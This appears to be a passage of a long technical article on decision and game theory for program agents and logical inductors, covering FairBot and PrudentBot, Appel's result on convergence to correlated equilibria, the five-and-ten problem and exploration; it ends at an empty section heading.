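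A small delay in a program's reaction can make PrudentBot defect against it. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant that cooperates if it can prove that a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists. The variant is still a kind of grim trigger, but it reacts one level later than FairBot, so it cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1. PrudentBot ignores only level 0, so it concludes that the variant can be exploited. PrudentBot defects from level 2, the variant retaliates from level 4, and the real result is mutual defection, even though both programs would have cooperated with FairBot.

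### How a fair player might reason

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a post from August 2026, restates FairBot's rule in terms of betrayal to make cooperation between modal agents easier to follow. You betray me if you defect even though there is a proof that I cooperate. A fair player defects only if it can't rule out that its opponent will betray it.

In the comments, the author retells this as a story about days. Suppose you and I are both fair and you defect on Wednesday. Then I must have betrayed you on Tuesday, by defecting when you had not defected on Monday. But I'm fair too, so I defected on Tuesday only because you betrayed me on Monday, which means you did defect on Monday. This is a contradiction, so you never defect. The argument needs only three days and doesn't use Löb's theorem, although proving that the new rule is equivalent to the old one still does.

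An earlier post, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, gave a similarly short argument. One commenter wrote that modal agents open up a dimension of "discursive time", a phrase borrowed from Sam Eisenstat, in which they can discuss and perhaps bargain without a physical clock. The commenter also asked whether there are other kinds of discursive time, and whether a program that uses one kind could deal with a program that uses another.

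### Copying a program while it runs

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, thinks that modeling players as trying to prove theorems about each other is poorly motivated. While discussing with Demski how a single game between players who know each other's code can resemble a repeated one, Kosoy suggested a game that uses a clock. Two programs receive each other's code and run at the same time. Each must always have an answer ready and may change it any number of times. After every step, the game stops with some small probability, and the programs' current answers become the players' moves.

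A program can now play something like tit-for-tat within a single encounter. It starts with "cooperate", simulates the other program, and changes its answer to match the other's. If the game stops with probability ε after each step, 1 − ε acts as the discount factor in a repeated game. Kosoy concludes copying is a Nash equilibrium if ε is small enough. With the usual payoffs and a copier that is always one step behind, the discount factor must be at least 2/3, the earlier threshold for tit-for-tat, so ε can be at most 1/3.

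That conclusion depends on the copier keeping up with the other program. Suppose simulating one step of the other program takes two steps, so the copier's answer at step 2,000 matches the other program's answer at step 1,000. A cheating program can cooperate until the chance of the game lasting that long has dropped to 1/4, then defect. With probability 3/4, the game stops before the defection and the cheat gets 3. With probability 3/16, it stops after the defection but before the copier starts defecting, and the cheat gets 5. With probability 1/16, it stops when both are defecting, and the cheat gets 1. The average is 3.25, more than the 3 from honest copying. Making ε smaller doesn't help, because the cheat can wait longer before defecting. To prevent this, the game could show each program the other's current answer, or the copier could check the other program's code for planned defections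 instead of waiting for them to happen.

The random stopping time is also essential. The one-hour match ends at a known moment, so it has the same last-round problem as a repeated game of fixed length.

### What a logical inductor would have to add

A commenter on Mennen's post called modal combat "increasingly deprecated" compared with studying how logical inductors make decisions. Logical inductors are better models of uncertainty, but their prices lack the two features that give the programs in modal combat a history.

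FairBot summarizes the past only by whether it can prove "the other player cooperates", and one defection at any earlier level makes that unprovable for good. A logical inductor's price for the same statement can stay high despite many defections. In a long series of games, the inductor could imitate FairBot by cooperating whenever its price for the opponent's cooperation is above 0.50. An opponent who cooperates in 60% of the games, with no pattern that an efficient trader can find, keeps the price near 0.60. The inductor therefore keeps cooperating and averages 1.8 a game, while the opponent averages 3.8. A threshold of 0.99 would limit the opponent to defecting in about 1% of games. A threshold of exactly 1 might stop the inductor from ever cooperating, because the price of an unproved statement can approach 1 without reaching it.

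The other feature is a common scale. Two FairBots at level 3 both depend on what happened at levels 0, 1 and 2, and in Kosoy's game both programs run on the same clock. Two logical inductors have no such scale, because one inductor's day 2 is not a round that the other took part in. They also have no equivalent of level 0. If each cooperates when it expects the other to cooperate, their early prices could lead them to settle on either cooperation or defection, and the logical induction criterion allows almost any early prices.

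Barasz and colleagues listed the use of probabilities in place of proofs as an open problem. One possible route is a relative of Löb's theorem that Critch used, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, to give another proof of cooperation. With □ standing for "it is provable that", Payor's lemma says that

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box(\Box x \to x) \to x, \text{ then } \vdash x,$$

where ⊢ means that the axioms prove what follows. According to *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, the lemma may have a probabilistic version in a way that breaks for Löb's theorem. If so, players who are unsure about each other's code could cooperate for much the same reason as two FairBots do.

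## What do logical inductors end up playing against each other?

Logical inductors have no common scale of levels to reason along, but they can play the same game day after day and learn from the results. In 2018 Alex Appel worked out where this leads, in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*. It heads the list of new research write-ups in MIRI's *June 2018 Newsletter* (2018). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers developed logical induction.)

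Appel argues that if logical inductors of similar strength play the same game every day, each making the best reply to its own prices, the long-run frequencies of their joint moves approach the correlated equilibria of the one-round game. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by departing from an assigned move. Appel qualifies the claim with "Kinda" in the title, mainly because it relies on an assumption about how much a player's own move reveals about the other players' moves.

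### Choosing a move from prices

Each day, a player's market has a price for every joint outcome of that day's game. The row driver's prices for one day of Chicken might look like this.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row driver swerves** | 0.588 | 0.392 |
| **Row driver goes straight** | 0.012 | 0.008 |

The row driver is 98% sure that it will swerve. The remaining 2% allows for exploration, or occasionally trying a move regardless of its expected payoff. If the row driver swerves, the probability that the other driver goes straight is 0.392/0.98, or 0.4. With the payoffs from the earlier table, swerving earns an average of 6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 4.4. If the row driver goes straight, the probability that the other driver also goes straight is 0.008/0.02, which is again 0.4. Going straight therefore earns an average of only 7 × 0.6 = 4.2, so the row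 driver swerves.

This calculation uses the driver's own move as evidence about the other driver's. Appel's companion post, *Two Notions of Best Response*, calls the result an evidential best response. A causal best response is the move that earns most against one fixed set of probabilities for the other players' moves. The two agree here because the 0.4 is the same in both rows, which means the prices are subjectively independent of the player's move.

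The definition of correlated equilibrium uses the causal comparison, which is what a player would gain by switching while everyone else's moves stayed the same. Appel therefore assumes "no subjective dependencies" in the limit, meaning that after enough days, a player's probabilities for the others' moves would not change if it learned its own move.

### Accurate forecasts and correlated equilibrium

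Appel says that the proof is essentially an older one about ordinary players. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, studied two players who repeat a game, forecast each other's moves, and make the best reply to the forecast each time. They require the forecasts to be calibrated. To make this exact, let $N(p,t)$ be the number of rounds up to round $t$ with forecast $p$, and let $\rho(p,j,t)$ be the fraction of those rounds in which the opponent made move $j$. Calibration means that for every move $j$,

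$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \sum_p \big|\rho(p,j,t) - p_j\big|\,\frac{N(p,t)}{t} = 0.$$

If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria.

In Chicken, swerving is the best reply whenever the other driver goes straight with probability above 1/3. Suppose a driver forecast that probability as 0.4 in 200 games and 0.9 in another 100, and swerved in all 300. If the forecasts were calibrated, the other driver went straight in about 80 of the 200 games and 90 of the 100, or 57% of the total. This average has to be above 1/3 because both forecasts were. Swerving was therefore the best reply to what the other driver actually did across the games in which this driver swerved, which is the correlated-equilibrium condition for swerving. The same reasoning works for going straight.

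For games with more moves, the beliefs to which a given move is a best reply form a convex set. If a move is best against each of two probability distributions, it is best against any mixture of them, because a weighted average of two true inequalities is also true.

Foster and Vohra assume that a player who is indifferent between two moves always breaks the tie the same way, and they give an example of what can happen otherwise. Two players in matching pennies each forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, so both are always indifferent. Both play heads in even-numbered rounds and tails in odd-numbered ones. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the player who wants the coins to match wins every round. A logical inductor would learn this pattern, because its forecasts must become accurate on every efficiently computable selection of rounds, including the even-numbered ones.

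Foster and Vohra cite David Oakes's 1985 proof that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes, which also seems to be a problem for logical inductors. An opponent who sees the forecast probability of going straight can go straight exactly when it is below 0.5, so the forecast is always wrong by at least 0.5. Foster and Vohra randomise the forecasts instead, which keeps a player calibrated whatever the opponent does. A logical inductor is deterministic, but it can treat this opponent's move like the earlier sentences about their own price, with its price staying close to 0.5 while the opponent goes straight about half the time.

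### The proof for market prices

A market's prices may never be exactly the same on two days, so Appel groups similar ones together. The prices of the joint outcomes form a point in a space with one dimension per outcome, so four for Chicken. Appel covers this space with finitely many small convex cells and blurs their edges to keep traders' orders continuous, so a day with prices near an edge might count 0.7 towards one cell and 0.3 towards its neighbour. Every ordinary cell fits within a small distance ε of a central point. Two special cells collect the days on which the prices of all the outcomes add up to noticeably less or more than 1. These two cells stop mattering because a logical inductor learns that exactly one outcome will happen.

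Suppose a player keeps making some move, say swerving, in a lasting share of the games. Some cells contain no prices for which swerving is a best response. Appel had already proved a lemma that the share of days on which the prices are in such a cell and the player swerves goes to zero. The lemma relies on exploration, because the player has to find out that some other move has a higher payoff.

In each remaining cell, calibration makes the actual frequency of every joint outcome agree with its price at the cell's centre, to within about ε. Write $q_C$ for the centre's forecast of the other players' moves given that this player swerves, and $n_C$ for the number of days on which the prices were in cell $C$ and the player swerved. Over all the days when the player swerved, the others' moves had frequencies close to

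$$\frac{\sum_C n_C\, q_C}{\sum_C n_C}.$$

If there are no subjective dependencies, swerving is a causal best response to each of these forecasts, and by convexity it is also a best response to their average. Making the cells smaller removes the remaining error. Appel repeats the argument for every player, which gives a correlated equilibrium.

The calibration step seems to need the result of each game to arrive before the next game, a condition the post does not state. Without it, a logical inductor can look badly calibrated at some dates, however good its forecasts were, as the clusters of remote digits showed. The condition is natural for players who watch each other move, but it would fail if they had to compute each other's moves and the computations took longer and longer.

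Even with prompt results, the players may not settle on one equilibrium. The proof shows that every distribution the frequencies keep returning to is a correlated equilibrium, so play could drift from one such equilibrium to another forever. Hart and Mas-Colell say the same of their procedure, which converges to the set of correlated equilibria but not necessarily to a point in it.

### Why one's own move must not be evidence

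An example in *Two Notions of Best Response* shows why the proof can't use evidential best responses throughout. A player faces a wizard who casts a curse with probability 0.8 on even-numbered turns and 0.5 on odd-numbered turns. Eating a toad beforehand weakens the curse but is unpleasant. The following payoffs fit the post's results: without the toad, the player gets 1 if there is no curse and 0 if there is; with the toad, the player gets 0.9 if there is no curse and 0.1 if there is.

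On even turns, eating the toad earns 0.26 on average and refusing it earns 0.20, so the player nearly always eats. On odd turns both earn 0.50, and the player eats half the time. Eating is therefore a best response on every turn. But most of the eating happens on the dangerous even turns, while nearly all the refusals happen on odd ones. Averaged over all turns, the player gets 0.34 after eating and about 0.50 after refusing, which makes eating look like a mistake.

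The causal comparison gives the right answer. On the turns when the player ate the toad, the wizard cast the curse 70% of the time. Against a 70% chance of a curse, eating earns 0.34 and refusing earns 0.30. So eating can be an evidential best response to each of several beliefs but not to their mixture, and the averaging step would fail.

### Taking turns at Chicken

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the theorem would be less interesting if logical inductors always reached a Nash equilibrium. Appel shows that they don't always do so, using the two inductors, A and B, that learn to take turns at Chicken. Only A swerves in half of their games, and only B swerves in the other half.

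It is easy to check that this is a correlated equilibrium. When A swerves, B is going straight, and switching would change A's payoff from 2 to 0. When A goes straight, B is swerving, and switching would change A's payoff from 7 to 6. Each case makes up half of the games, so the two sums in the definition are

$$\tfrac12(0-2) = -1 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(6-7) = -\tfrac12.$$

Neither of A's sums is positive, and B's are the same. The frequencies don't match any of the three Nash equilibria. In two of them, the same driver swerves every time. In the third, the drivers move independently and crash in one game out of nine, whereas A and B crash only when they explore.

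Appel adds that taking turns is a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, by the folk theorem. It doesn't need the threats that the folk theorem usually relies on, because on any given day each driver is making the best reply to the other.

Taking turns, however, gives the drivers an average payoff of only 4.5, less than the 14/3 from the independent equilibrium or the 5 from the referee's scheme. The argument gives no reason to expect the players to move towards correlated equilibria with higher payoffs. Appel calls the example contrived, but finds it very plausible that logical inductors will pick up arbitrary patterns like this and keep to them.

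Foster and Vohra prove that in almost every game, players who are merely calibrated can learn any of the correlated equilibria. In Chicken, the drivers could reach the referee's scheme by repeating a three-day cycle in which both swerve on the first day, only the row driver swerves on the second, and only the column driver swerves on the third. Whenever the row driver is about to swerve, it forecasts a probability of 1/2 that the other will go straight. This is calibrated, because the column driver goes straight on one of the two days when the row driver swerves.

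Logical inductors could not keep that cycle going. A trader would soon notice that both drivers swerve on every third day. The row driver's market would then assign a probability near 1 to the other driver swerving on that day, and the row driver would go straight to get 7 instead of 6. To earn the referee's 5, the inductors would need a signal that each of them could see only in part. They could keep taking turns, because neither driver would gain by changing its move even when it knows what the other will do. So the theorem limits logical inductors to the correlated equilibria, but it doesn't follow that they can reach all of them.

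Appel doesn't expect play to converge to a Nash equilibrium in general either, because in some games a small departure from the only Nash equilibrium gives the players reasons to move further away. The best-known example is a game with three moves per player, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. Shapley's players use fictitious play, in which each assumes that the other will keep choosing moves with the same overall frequencies as in the past. As Foster and Vohra describe, play cycles through six of the nine outcomes and stays longer at each one every time. It never gets close to the Nash equilibrium, where each player's payoff is 1/3, or to the correlated equilibrium that gives the six outcomes equal probability, where each player's payoff is 1/2. Overall frequencies are too crude a summary here, because a player who has seen the same move a thousand times in a row should expect it again.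 A logical inductor has traders that would profit from such runs.

### A much stronger opponent

The theorem fails when one player can simulate the other. In Appel's example, a weak logical inductor plays matching pennies against a far stronger one. The strong inductor wants the coins to match. It can simulate the weak one's market to find out which move has the higher expected payoff according to that market, but it can't predict the days on which the weak inductor explores. The weak inductor wants a mismatch, which gives it a payoff of 1. It gets 0 if both play tails and a small payoff ε, say 0.1, if both play heads.

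In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose nearly at random and the weak inductor averages 0.53. But in repeated play against the strong inductor, the weak one ends up playing heads almost every day and getting 0.1. Appel compares this to Death in Damascus, a philosophical puzzle in which a man tries to flee from Death, who has predicted where he will go.

Suppose the weak inductor has so far played tails only when exploring. Its opponent expected heads each time, so tails has always earned 1. Tails now looks better than heads, so the inductor starts to choose it deliberately. The opponent foresees those choices and matches them, which earns the inductor 0 and lowers the average for tails. When this average falls below 0.1, the inductor goes back to heads, and later exploration raises the average again. In the long run, about one in ten of its tails plays is exploratory and earns 1,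 while the rest are deliberate and earn 0.

Over 10,000 days, for example, it might explore tails 100 times and choose tails on purpose 900 times. It earns 900 from the remaining 9,000 days, when it chooses heads, and 100 from exploration, for an overall average of 0.1 a day. If exploration becomes rarer over time, as Appel assumes, so do the deliberate tails, and the frequency of heads approaches 1.

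Permanent heads from both players is not a correlated equilibrium, because the weak inductor would gain 0.9 by switching to tails if the opponent's move stayed fixed at heads. But if the weak inductor switched deliberately, the opponent would not still play heads, and the weak inductor would earn nothing, so its play is hard to call a mistake. Its prices reflect this. The probability that the opponent plays tails is about 0.9 given that the weak inductor plays tails, and about 0 given that it plays heads. There is a subjective dependency, since the weak inductor's own move is strong evidence about its opponent's.

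### Do similar players satisfy the assumption?

Appel suggests that the assumption should hold, roughly, when a player has at least about as much computing power as the others. This is reasonable, because a player that can already forecast its opponent well has little to learn about the opponent from its own move. But the proof uses the assumption without deriving it from any measure of strength. A commenter on the post asked whether Appel could prove the assumption in some non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players.

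Two logical inductors can fail to reach a correlated equilibrium even when they are equally strong. Suppose two exact copies of one inductor play the Prisoner's Dilemma, receive the same inputs, and use the same random numbers to decide when to explore. They make the same move every day, so each copy learns that both get 3 when it cooperates and both get 1 when it defects. Because each copy compares payoffs conditional on its own move, they settle on mutual cooperation, which isn't a correlated equilibrium.

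If the copies explore on different days, their moves are less closely linked, and it isn't obvious which outcome they will reach. The theorem requires players similar enough that neither can simulate the other, but not so similar that each can use itself as a model of the other. Nobody seems to have defined that boundary precisely. Until somebody does, the theorem is best read as conditional on what the players come to believe. It doesn't establish which pairs of inductors will form those beliefs.

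### Payoffs on later days

If the assumption holds, logical inductors defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so cooperation is never a best response to subjectively independent prices, and its frequency goes to zero.

It happens even though the players have everything that a game history requires. In Appel's setting, they play the same game against the same opponent every day, with a shared numbering of the rounds. But each player chooses its move for that day's payoff alone, so the history improves its forecasts without changing what it tries to achieve. If one of them faced a tit-for-tat player, it would learn to predict tit-for-tat perfectly, including that a defection today brings a defection tomorrow. It would still defect every day and average 1, when steady cooperation would earn it 3.

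Economists and computer scientists had been proving theorems of this type for decades, and Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, had already asked what such theorems are for. Much of the work they surveyed shows that when players repeat a game, some learning method converges to an equilibrium of the one-round game. They argue that proving such convergence is not well motivated in itself, because a player in a repeated game can't separate learning from teaching. Their example is the following game.

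| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player earns one more from Down than from Up, whatever the column player does. If the row player always chooses Down, the column player learns to choose Left, and the row player gets 2 while the column player gets 1. If the row player always chooses Up, the column player learns to choose Right, and they get 3 and 2. According to the theorem, two logical inductors would end up playing Down and Left, which is the only correlated equilibrium but is worse for both players than Up and Right.

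Shoham and colleagues make the same complaint about no-regret learning, which requires players to do at least as well in the long run as if they had played any single move throughout. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this standard requires them to defect every time. It assumes that the opponent would have played the same moves regardless, so it ignores the possibility that the opponent would have learned to behave differently.

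The objection is strong against anyone who offers convergence as proof that the players are doing well. Appel mostly makes a more modest claim about what a certain kind of agent will do. Shoham and colleagues accept description as a legitimate goal, but ask for good reasons to think that the agents really learn that way. For logical inductors, the rule for choosing moves is the doubtful part, because the logical induction criterion covers only the prices. An agent could use the same prices to pursue something other than today's payoff.

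Suppose an inductor playing against tit-for-tat chooses each move to maximize its total payoff over today and tomorrow. If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and the inductor plans to cooperate tomorrow, cooperating today earns 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting earns 5 + 0 = 5. If the inductor plans to defect tomorrow, cooperating today earns 3 + 5 = 8 and defecting earns 5 + 1 = 6. Cooperating today also earns more when tit-for-tat is about to defect, with a total of 3 against 1 if the inductor plans to cooperate tomorrow and 5 against 2 if it plans to defect. So looking one day ahead is enough for permanent cooperation with tit-for-tat. Two inductors that both looked ahead would be a harder case, because each would be trying to influence the other's later moves. Appel's proof does not extend to them, since their moves would no longer be best replies in that day's game.

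## What does a logical inductor believe about moves it does not make?

An agent that chooses by comparing expected payoffs needs an estimate for every move, including the ones it will reject. In the Chicken example, the row driver could estimate what would happen if it went straight because it did so 2% of the time. If it never went straight, it would have to divide one near-zero price by another to get the estimate, and the result could be almost anything. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that this can trap an agent in a bad choice forever, even when the better choice is obvious.

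### The five-and-ten problem

Every day, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. It uses a logical inductor to estimate how much it will get if it takes each bill, then takes the one with the higher estimate. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads the agent to end up always taking the 5, though we would expect it to learn to take the 10.

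This inductor works much like the usual one, except that a single trader starts with most of the money. That trader deals in conditional contracts, which are bets that both sides cancel if some condition fails. The buyer of a contract on taking the 10 pays a price now. If the agent takes the 10, the buyer receives whatever the agent gets, and if the agent takes the 5, the buyer gets a refund.

Traders can build such contracts from ordinary shares, as the researcher Sam Eisenstat mentioned in a comment on the post. Suppose a trader wants to bet, at a price of 0.30, that the agent will get ten dollars if it takes the 10. The trader buys one share in "the agent takes the 10 and gets ten dollars" and sells 0.30 shares in "the agent takes the 10". If the agent takes the 5, both sentences are false, so the trader's share is worthless and the trader owes nothing. If the agent takes the 10, the trader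 gains 0.70 if the agent gets the ten dollars and loses 0.30 if it doesn't.

On day 1, the rich trader buys contracts on taking the 5 whenever they cost less than 5 dollars and sells them whenever they cost more, which keeps their price at 5 dollars. It also offers contracts on taking the 10 for 10 cents each. A second trader correctly expects the 10 to be worth 10 dollars, but it has only 30 cents left, and the three contracts it buys aren't enough to move the price. The agent compares 5 dollars with 10 cents and takes the 5.

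The contracts on the 5 cost 5 dollars and pay 5 dollars, so nobody gains or loses on them. The contracts on the 10 are void, and the second trader gets its 30 cents back. If the agent had taken the 10, the rich trader would have owed 30 dollars against the 30 cents it received. Instead, the rich trader starts day 2 with as much money as before and makes the same offers again. The second trader was right about the 10 but made no money from it, so it will have no more influence on day 2 than it had on day 1.

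The trick requires each day's result to arrive before the next day's bets. Otherwise the rich trader's possible losses would accumulate in the plausible worlds where the agent took the 10. Garrabrant notes that if results arrive slowly, the trader can use the same trick on days spaced further apart.

None of this violates the logical induction criterion. The market correctly predicts that the agent will take the 5 and correctly values it. It is wrong only about the 10, and no trader can profit from that error because every bet on it is cancelled. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested in 2016 that there were intuitive reasons to expect a logical inductor to have reasonable beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take. The five-and-ten problem shows that the criterion doesn't guarantee such beliefs.

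The same gap can appear in the one-hour match. If a program's smaller versions defected in all ten thousand small matches, the results only show how opponents behave towards a defector. No opponent faced a cooperative version of the program, so a false belief that cooperation would achieve nothing could persist through any number of such matches.

### Is the rich trader a fair test?

The commenter William_S asked whether the rich trader represents the real difficulty or is just one way to make the agent fail. Eisenstat replied that researchers often resort to something like worst-case analysis because it is hard to work out exactly how a logical inductor's prices will move. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called that a difficult question.

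Smaller errors can cause trouble too. *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 post, points out that conditional estimates get worse as the condition becomes less likely, because the calculation divides by the condition's probability. If one of the prices is wrong by 0.001, the conditional estimate is wrong by 0.002 when the agent takes the action half the time, and by 0.5 when it takes the action one time in 500.

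William_S also proposed a repair in which the algorithm, before each decision, adds traders with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum, so that the rich trader would have to lose its wealth. Eisenstat didn't see how this would work, because the contracts are void unless the agent actually takes the 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that.

### Can proofs rule out the false belief?

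Agents that rely on proofs can make the same mistake. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that looks for a proof that taking the 5 leads to a better result than taking the 10. It takes the 5 if it finds such a proof and the 10 otherwise.

The agent will take the 5 if it finds a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If a proof exists, the agent will find it and take the 5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent's axioms can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they also prove the statement itself. An agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the 5.

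The usual remedy is the chicken rule, which makes an agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it recalled an older result that agents don't need this rule if they can tell whether any statement is provable, as they could with a device that tells them whether any program halts. cousin_it concluded that the first obstacle seemed to come from the approximation, not from the ideal it approximates.

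Eisenstat agreed that ideas about provability can solve this version of the problem, and that they fit naturally with logical induction. The solution gives probability 1 to everything already proved and makes each day's prices obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". The agent can easily prove "if it takes the 10, it gets ten dollars". Whenever this statement holds, "it takes the 10" and "it takes the 10 and gets ten dollars" are either both true or both false, so they have the same price. As long as that price is above zero, dividing one by the other gives exactly 1, and the rich trader can't make the 10 look worthless.

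But this works only because the payoffs are so easy to prove. Eisenstat described the five-and-ten problem as an illustration, and said the real aim is to handle decisions where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action leads to and has to generalise from other cases. The one-hour match is such a decision, because the program can't prove how its opponent will respond to cooperation. Eisenstat thought these problems would need new ideas.

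### Learning from occasional experiments

Exploration addresses the problem more directly. A deterministic program can explore by predicting its own choice and sometimes doing the opposite. Garrabrant's agent takes the 10 whenever the market's probability that it will do so is below a small number ε, and follows the same rule for the 5. Otherwise it compares expected payoffs as before.

Suppose ε is 0.01. The price of "the agent takes the 10" then settles near the threshold, like the prices of the earlier sentences about their own price. The agent takes the 10 on about one day in a hundred, at times the market can't predict.

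The rich trader's error now costs it $9.90 for each contract on the 10 that it sells for 10 cents on a day when the agent explores. If it sells one contract a day and can afford to lose $990, it will run out of money after about 100 exploratory days, or 10,000 days in all. Traders who value the 10 correctly collect the money and push up the price. The agent then takes the 10 on all but about 1% of days.

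Decision markets have a similar problem and a similar remedy. In a decision market, an organisation opens a separate prediction market for each option, uses the forecasts to pick one, and cancels all trades in the other markets. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) notes that this can give traders a reason to misreport their beliefs and manipulate the decision. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2014 that traders have an incentive to be honest exactly when the decision maker commits to giving every option some chance of being chosen and adjusts the rewards to match. An option with a 1% chance of being chosen would carry 100 times the usual reward or penalty, so a false forecast about it loses as much on average as any other. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also uses partly random choice to reward honest predictions about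 options that the decision maker will probably reject. In a logical inductor with constant exploration, the stakes don't need to be scaled up, because even small average losses add up without limit.

A player that will play only one match can hardly risk using it to experiment. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* explained that it mostly doesn't have to, because similar but simpler agents have already done most of the exploring. An agent with a brain of size 10<sup>1000</sup> can simulate one of size 10<sup>999</sup> choosing between the 5 and the 10, and learn from the result. In the one-hour match, a few of the program's smaller versions will have cooperated, whatever the others did, so the record now contains the cases of cooperation that were missing.

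### The cost of exploring

The post's author replied that the agents still explore as often as before, so each one risks being the one that tries something terrible. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If an agent makes 100 decisions and has a 0.01 probability of trying a fatal option in each, it has about a 37% chance of surviving.

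Garrabrant's 2020 talk *What would I do? Self-prediction in simple algorithms* covers the same trap and the same repair. When an audience member suggested that the exploration rule was awful, Garrabrant agreed but called it the best thing available for now. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that randomising over actions would fix the problem for an agent that maximises expected payoff with a logical inductor's probabilities, but, like Garrabrant, they aren't satisfied with a theory that requires randomisation.

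The agent could explore less often over time, but this is surprisingly hard to arrange. Suppose it explores on day n, by taking the 10, only if the price of "the agent takes the 10" is below 1/n. A comment under Garrabrant's talk shows how traders can defeat any such schedule that is easy to compute. On days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, one trader makes the 10 look worthless, while another keeps the price just above 1/n, so the exploration rule never applies. The second trader loses every bet, but at one share on each of these days, it loses only slightly more than 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 11 cents, in total. It can therefore keep betting indefinitely, and the agent takes the 5 on all of these days.

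To prevent this, the agent has to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a fast program can pick out. It can still explore on a share of days that tends to zero. However, *A difficulty with density-zero exploration* (2018) points out that the guarantee of continued exploration depends on quick feedback. If the agent stopped exploring, a trader would normally profit by selling shares in "the agent explores today". When results take very long to arrive, selling every day could put the trader in unlimited debt. If the trader waits for each result before selling again, it can sell on only a few widely spaced days, and the prices on those days may add up to very little. The logical induction criterion then no longer ensures that the agent keeps exploring.

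### Explored moves are harder to predict

Garrabrant considers another problem more serious than the danger. An agent can now take the same action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule applies, and other players may be able to predict only the first case.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who won't steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. If the agent steals only as a rare experiment, the theft may go well for it, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or sees no point in punishing an isolated theft. If the agent concludes that stealing benefits it and makes a habit of it, the interviewer will foresee this and hire somebody else.

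Garrabrant shows the effect exactly with a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor gives you a large sum only if it expects you to turn down a smaller one. The agent again takes a 5 or a 10, but it also receives 100 times the market's probability that it will take the 5. The market, which acts as the predictor, is the agent's own logical inductor, so it has the same information as the agent. With ε at 0.01, the payoffs are as follows.

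| Agent's usual choice | Market's probability of the 5 | Payoff from taking the 5 | Payoff from taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| The 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 gets 104, including a bonus of 99. On the rare days when it explores and takes the 10, it gets 109, because the market didn't predict the exploration and still gave the 5 a probability of 0.99. The 10 looks better by 5, so the agent starts to choose it on purpose. Once the market learns this, the bonus falls to 1 and the agent gets 11. It can't learn to return to the 5, because it gets only 6 when it explores that option. With very rare exploration, the agent ends up with about 10 a day, although 105 was available.

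The agent's estimates are accurate throughout. Whatever the market's probability is on a given day, taking the 10 pays 5 more than taking the 5. But the agent can't learn from its experiments how that probability would change if it became the kind of agent that takes the 5.

A predictor that could foresee the experiments would remove this difficulty. It would pay the bonus when the agent was about to explore the 5 and withhold it when the agent was about to explore the 10. The agent would then see 105 for the 5 and 10 for the 10, and learn to take the 5. (Garrabrant's second obstacle, about information that an agent would do better to ignore, remains even with a predictor like that.)

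### Defecting against an imitator

The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma when an agent based on a logical inductor meets an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose the opponent forecasts that the agent will cooperate with probability p, and then cooperates with probability p itself. This is a kind of reciprocity that needs no earlier rounds, since the opponent responds to a prediction and not to a past move. If the agent cooperates with probability p and the forecast is accurate, it averages

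$$p \cdot 3p + (1-p)\,\big(5p + (1-p)\big) = 1 + 3p - p^2.$$

This rises from 1 for constant defection to 3 for constant cooperation, so the agent does best to cooperate every time.

Suppose the agent starts by cooperating except when it explores, and p, its forecast probability that the opponent cooperates, is 0.99. Its experiments with defection don't change the forecast, so cooperating earns 3 × 0.99 = 2.97 and defecting earns 5 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 4.96. The agent learns to defect. The opponent notices and defects more often too, but the agent treats this as unrelated to its own choices. Once p has fallen to 0.01, cooperating earns 0.03 and defecting earns 1.04, so the agent has no incentive to return to cooperating.

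The two identical inductors in the previous section learned to cooperate because they explored on the same days, so each saw the other defect whenever it experimented with defection. An imitator that is uncertain about when the agent will explore can't match those experiments, however faithfully it copies the agent's habits. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) reports a similar result for NicerBot, a player that cooperates slightly more often than it expects its opponent to. Agents that choose with logical inductors defect against NicerBot, whether they use the evidential or the causal notion of a best response. One commenter described exploration as systematically cutting the agent's links to anything that predicts it, including links that would have been useful.

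### Other ways to get the missing evidence

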